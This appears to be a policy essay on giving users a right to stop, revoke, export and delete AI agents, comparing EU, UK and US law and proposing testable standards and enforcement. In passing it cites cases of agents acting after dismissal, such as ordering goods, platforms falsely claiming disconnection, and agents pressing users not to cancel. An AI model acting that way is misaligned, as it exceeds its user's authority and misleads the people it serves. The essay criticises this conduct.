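*The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, gives the example of an agent that accidentally shares credentials or confidential emails while managing an inbox. It warns that agents could become "black boxes" without robust oversight. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control*, a set of principles for AI financial products, includes a right to oversee and override what an AI system does on someone's behalf.

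### Whether existing law is enough

A platform could reply that contract, privacy and security law already cover this. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) seems to start from existing law. Black reports in *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* that the CMA published a research report in March 2026, along with guidance on how businesses that use AI agents can comply with consumer law.

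Existing law deals well with dishonesty. A platform that displays "disconnected" while holding a working token misleads its customers, which consumer law in the UK, the EU and the United States already forbids. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure and to hold it no longer than necessary. A regulator could reasonably find that keeping a departed user's refresh token breaks both rules.

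The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, may also help. In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet agent. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, reports that the court, judging by the evidence so far, treated the customer who instructs Comet as the one entering Amazon's systems under the Act. By the same reasoning, a platform that keeps logging in after its user has dismissed the agent may be acting for itself and without permission. This extension of the ruling is untested, and people can usually sue under the Act only if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year.

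Existing law is weakest on speed. The GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to answer a request, and California gives it 45 days. Those limits suit a company that has to search its archives, but an agent that sends one email every ten minutes would send 4,320 in 30 days. The GDPR requires companies to act without undue delay even within that month, but users have no quick way to enforce this.

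These laws regulate recurring charges (ROSCA), designated services (the Digital Markets Act) and bank accounts (open-banking rules), not the agent's authority itself. An American who uses a free agent from a small company may find that none of them covers the agent's access to their mailbox.

Finally, these laws mostly help after something has gone wrong. The UK law firm Bristows warns in *Spotlight on agentic AI* that decisions an agent took without human checkpoints may be hard to undo, and that with less oversight, errors may go unnoticed until it is too late.

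Existing law can therefore punish a platform for falsely claiming to have disconnected, and in the EU it covers much of cancellation and deletion. It does little to make a platform stop an agent quickly or give up access to the user's accounts. A few specific duties would fill that gap without a new legal code for AI agents.

### Zhang and Xu's delegation rights

One economics proposal includes such duties. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study who should decide whether a person may use an agent in their own account, for example at a shop that would prefer customers to browse by hand. They define a delegation right as the account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The right is revocable and limited in scope, so the agent may do nothing its user couldn't do. The agent represents the user and doesn't become an owner of the account.

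In one model, a user, an agent company and a host (the shop or other connected service) each invest before they bargain over the gains. If the host can ban agents at will, the user and the agent company invest too little because the host could shut them out once they have spent the money, a problem economists call hold-up. An unconditional right for users to bring an agent reduces hold-up, but the agent company then spends too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm its agent causes.

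Their compromise, certified delegation, sets a limit on an agent's expected risk. A host can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can still refuse one that fails the standard. The limit at time *t* is

*K*ₜ = *K*(*I*ₜ),

where *I*ₜ is the information available at that time, including known vulnerabilities, agents' failures and complaints from third parties. The results of exit tests would fit naturally into *I*ₜ.

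Zhang and Xu want users to be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it was using. Revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work, and, "where applicable", require that data be deleted or its retention limited. The agent company would be responsible if it failed to respect a revocation. Makers of high-risk agents might also have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification.

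The incentive is the best part of the proposal. An agent company that ignored revocations could lose its protected access to every customer's accounts, which would probably hurt it more than a fine. But these duties are policy suggestions that the model does not derive, and the simulations only illustrate how the mechanism behaves. The section on revocation sets no time limits. Because of the words "where applicable", a company could also keep its copies wherever privacy law is weak. The paper is an academic proposal and has no legal force.

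The hold-up argument also applies to the agent platform. After a user has spent months teaching an agent, the platform can raise its price or loosen its privacy terms, and the user will put up with more if leaving means losing that work. A usable export reduces the platform's power to do this. So does a quick way to end its access, because the user can respond to a bad change of terms the same day.

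### Consumer groups, regulators and the US Senate

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organization, has gone furthest towards naming revocation as something people need. Its paper *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* records strong agreement among participants that consumers must be able to revoke or adjust an agent's permissions easily. It also describes the danger of "permission fatigue", where people get so many requests that they stop reading them. This is a good reason to give users one place to end all access instead of more prompts along the way.

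In June, Consumer Reports (2026) proposed a Consumer Welfare Standard for AI in financial services, with consumer control as one of its five categories. Consumer Reports also reported that 57% of Americans think existing laws don't adequately protect them from AI risks in that field, though this figure measures public confidence, not whether the laws are adequate. The standard would bind companies only if they adopted it or a legislature copied it.

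The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the research report that accompanied the UK guidance, observes that most consumer AI has so far been a tool that leaves monitoring and action to the user, though agents could change that. The report and the guidance help businesses apply the law but don't create a right to leave.

US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced the bill in July, but it has not become law. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as the first draft federal law on the power of AI agents, with enforcement through the FTC. The bill mainly aims to promote competition and consumer choice in the market for agents. More choice would make it easier to switch to another agent, and the bill's record-keeping duty would help people find out what the old agent did, but neither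 would end the old agent's access.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Traders outside the EU would have to comply if they target consumers there.

Several rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would help someone leaving. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every online subscription would need a termination button, that people could cancel online in a few clicks, and that they would keep a right to reach a human. The proposal also bans ten dark patterns outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that these include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An agent that answered each "cancel" with a new reason to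 stay could well break that rule.

Free trials would become paid plans only if the consumer expressly agreed at the end of the trial. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, welcomes this rule in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) but points out that it doesn't cover trials that cost a token amount, such as €1. The rule would probably cover many of the trials that an agent signs up for and its user forgets, but it would help little if the agent could also give the final agreement.

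Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. They could change the choice at any time. Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the company would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, such as an email, and provide accessible controls.

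This would give people a useful way to limit what an agent does. Matt Robb, whose forgotten "always allow" permissions let Muse give out his address, would have made an explicit choice about sales at the start. But the setting governs contracts, so changing it wouldn't by itself cancel a token or delete stored mail. An agent that only reads and summarizes messages may also fall outside the definition, because its actions have no legal effect for the user. Article 26 also doesn't cover financial services.

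According to Legal 500, if an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the proposal would also require the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting they chose. The same principle should apply when a user asks an agent whether to leave, since its provider profits if they stay. A simple rule would require an agent asked to cancel itself to link to the termination button before saying anything else.

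According to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, a summary of his work, Busch had also called for standard APIs (interfaces that software can use directly) for purchases, cancellations and withdrawals. With such an interface, a new agent could cancel the old agent's plan when the user asks, without clicking through pages designed to slow people down. The interface would need to require the user's confirmation, because otherwise a hijacked agent could cancel the user's insurance.

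None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, and Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves for later study whether the text protects people well when AI agents are involved.

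Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves by finding off switches. The Commission considered having companies turn off attention-maximizing features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt their business models. Her objection is about addictive design, but it applies even more strongly to an agent's access, because a person who has forgotten an agent won't look for its off switch. That access should therefore end automatically when nobody uses it, as a customer's consent does under the UK's 90-day banking rule.

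### Eight elements of a right to leave

The table lists what a complete right to leave would cover. The standards are suggestions, and an auditor with test accounts could check nearly all of them. Several are based on limits that companies or regulators already use, such as the 90-day limit in UK banking and OpenAI's 30-day limit for deleting chats.

| Element | Nearest existing law | Gap | Testable standard | Who carries the duty |
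|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Agency law, by analogy | No deadline; written for human agents | No new email, payment or booking more than 60 seconds after the command, including from sub-agents and scheduled tasks | Agent platform |
| Revoke | Open-banking rules | Bank data only | The service refuses old credentials within 5 minutes; unused grants end after 90 days | Connected service; the platform must also request revocation |
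| Cancel | ROSCA, New York City's rule, German button | Ends charges but not access | No more steps than joining; the confirmation page lists every connection still active | Whoever sells the plan |
| Export | GDPR Article 20, EU Data Act | Inferred memory and schedules uncertain or missing | Full memory, schedules and connection list within 24 hours, in a documented format | Agent platform |
| Delete | GDPR Article 17, California's deletion right | Disconnecting doesn't trigger it; many US users have no such right | Index, embeddings and memory notes gone within 7 days of the deletion date, backups within 30 | Agent platform and its subcontractors |
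| Notify third parties | GDPR Article 19 | Covers data, but not an agent's authority to place orders | Notice within 24 hours to every business with an open order | Agent platform |
| Confirm | GDPR Article 15 | The user has to ask, and can't check the answer | Signed receipt stating what ended, what the platform kept and why | Agent platform, with outside audits |
| Survive a sale | Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code | A permissive privacy policy avoids it; sales of a whole company escape it | 30 days' notice; no use of inherited credentials until the user agrees | Seller, buyer and connected service |

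The platform should stop the agent and revoke its access as soon as the user asks, without a survey or an offer to stay. It should delete the user's data after a short period, perhaps 14 days, so that the user can download their export and check that it opens. Users could waive this wait. A single "leave" button could start the whole process, so users wouldn't have to know the right order.

The 5-minute revocation limit would be the most technically disruptive requirement, because a service that relies on 60-minute self-contained tokens would have to change how it issues or checks them.

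Notifying third parties would have helped the café owner whose dismissed agent ordered $600 of beans. But such notices also reveal that someone used an agent and has stopped, which some people would rather keep private. The platform should therefore contact only businesses with an open order or standing arrangement, and let the user remove any of them from the list first.

### Objections and replies

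Companies will most often cite identity checks as the reason for a slow exit. These checks do protect people, since a hijacker could use an easy exit to destroy someone's records. But the risk varies greatly by action. An owner can reconnect an agent that a thief has cut off in a few minutes per service, but can't regain the privacy lost if the thief exports the agent's memory. Stopping an agent and revoking its access should therefore require only that the user is signed in, while export and deletion should require a fresh login and trigger a notice to every contact address on the account.

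Even so, a thief who plans to empty a bank account might first disconnect an agent that watches for unusual payments. The notice would give the owner some warning, and the bank's own alerts don't depend on the agent. A user who has lost access to the agent account can still revoke the agent's permissions at each connected service, so a failed identity check at the platform shouldn't prolong the agent's access.

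Platforms may also need records of what an agent did. If a hotel claims that an agent made a booking, the platform, the hotel and the user all have an interest in the log. Zhang and Xu would require both logs of authorizations, access, execution times and user confirmations, and deletion of relevant credentials or data after a revocation. A platform can do both if the log records actions without their content. For example, an entry could show that the agent emailed the hotel at 10:42 under a particular permission, while the platform deletes the email itself.

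Even such a log can reveal sensitive information, such as an email to a cancer clinic, so the platform should delete it by a fixed date. Thirteen months would be a sensible maximum, because the EU's current payments directive gives customers that long to report an unauthorized payment. The platform should store the log apart from the agent's memory, use it only for disputes and security, and give the departing user a copy. If a dispute is already under way, the platform could keep the relevant entries until it ends.

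A right to leave would burden small developers. According to Dolejš, the Digital Fairness Act would cover companies of any size and consider size only when setting penalties. But the most urgent duties take little work. If a platform with 2,000 users and four grants each closed, it would have to make 8,000 revocation requests, which one server could send in minutes. Removing one person's data from every backup is harder, but manageable if each user has a separate encryption key from the start.

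The duties should depend on what the agent can reach, with no exemption for companies with low revenue. Context.ai was small, but the tokens it held gave an attacker a way into Vercel. A developer whose agent reads public train timetables could skip the audit, while one with 500 connected mailboxes could not. Zhang and Xu similarly propose lighter requirements for low-risk tasks such as comparing products, and stricter ones for payments and private messages. They admit that certification could become a barrier to new companies. Free, shared software for revocation and receipts would reduce that risk, though some small developers would probably still give up.

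When a user runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own laptop, no company operates it, so no company can owe them a stop command or a deletion receipt. Much of the right is also unnecessary, because the agent's memory is on the user's own disk. The agent's access to accounts remains, but the companies that issued the keys and grants can end it as they would for any other agent.

Fining volunteers who write free software would be unfair, and it might not work because Article 26 applies to traders. A company that hosts OpenClaw for paying customers is a trader and should have the full duties. The company that supplies the language model should have the same duties for the text it stores. The volunteers could still ship an uninstaller that stops the background service, lists every key it finds and links to the page where the user can cancel each one. Package registries could require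 this before they list an agent, with little burden on anyone.

### Choosing how to enforce it

Fines suit large companies that have assets and a reputation to protect. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain cross-border infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a platform with €5 million in turnover, that is at most €300,000. When national authorities handle cases under the EU's cooperation rules, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

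Fines take a long time, however. Amazon's Prime case ran from June 2023 to September 2025, while an agent with a working token can do damage in an afternoon. A bankrupt platform may also be unable to pay. Fines are therefore better for duties that outsiders can check later, especially deletion and the accuracy of receipts. Signed receipts make such cases easier, since a regulator that finds a supposedly deleted email can use the receipt to show that the company made a false statement.

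Private lawsuits could compensate people, but most users lose too little to sue. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, but they have to prove the damage. ROSCA gives consumers no right to sue. Lawmakers could set a fixed sum for each ignored revocation, as the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act does with $500 per illegal call. At that rate, a platform that ignored one request from each of 1,000 users would owe $500,000, and no user would have to prove how much the continued access had harmed them. Fixed sums also attract lawyers who look for technical violations, so the law should give platforms a defence if they fix a fault and tell users promptly.

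Conditions set by app stores and APIs work much faster. Apple made developers add account deletion by threatening to reject apps without it, and Google can suspend an app's access to Gmail. A store or API provider could add the 60-second stop and the revocation test to its review. These conditions apply to any company that wants access, wherever it is based, but not to an agent that works by text message and logs in with saved passwords.

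Safety rules also give power to companies that sell competing agents. Google, for example, has Gemini and could remove a rival by reading a safety rule strictly. Zhang and Xu compare three possible certifiers. The host knows its own systems best but has a conflict of interest. A government agency is neutral but slow to update its standards. Independent auditors under public supervision cost somewhat more but separate the technical judgement from the host's interests. They are worth the extra cost for agents that read people's mail. A host should still be able to suspend an agent in an emergency, as long as it logs the reason, sets an end date and allows an appeal.

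The most dependable way to end an agent's access is to require the connected services to do it. A mail service can refuse a token even if the agent platform is bankrupt, abroad or dishonest. It usually has an incentive to keep its customers' trust, and regulators can already locate it. Connected services would have to list every authorized agent in one place, end an agent's access within five minutes of a request, and cancel grants that nobody uses. Banks in the UK and Australia already give customers such a list for account data and a way to end access.

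This duty doesn't affect data the platform has already copied, and it doesn't cover agents that sign in as the user. To reduce such logins, the law could require agent platforms to use a service's formal authorization wherever it exists, and to identify their agents when they log in any other way. Some services would offer no formal authorization because they want to keep agents out, and Zhang and Xu don't think delegation rights should force services to open unrestricted APIs. Customers of those services would still have to change their passwords by hand to cut off an agent.

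Lawmakers should start with the duty on connected services, because those services can end an agent's access even if the platform acts in bad faith. Fines for false receipts should come next, since only the platform and its subcontractors can delete their copies of a user's data.
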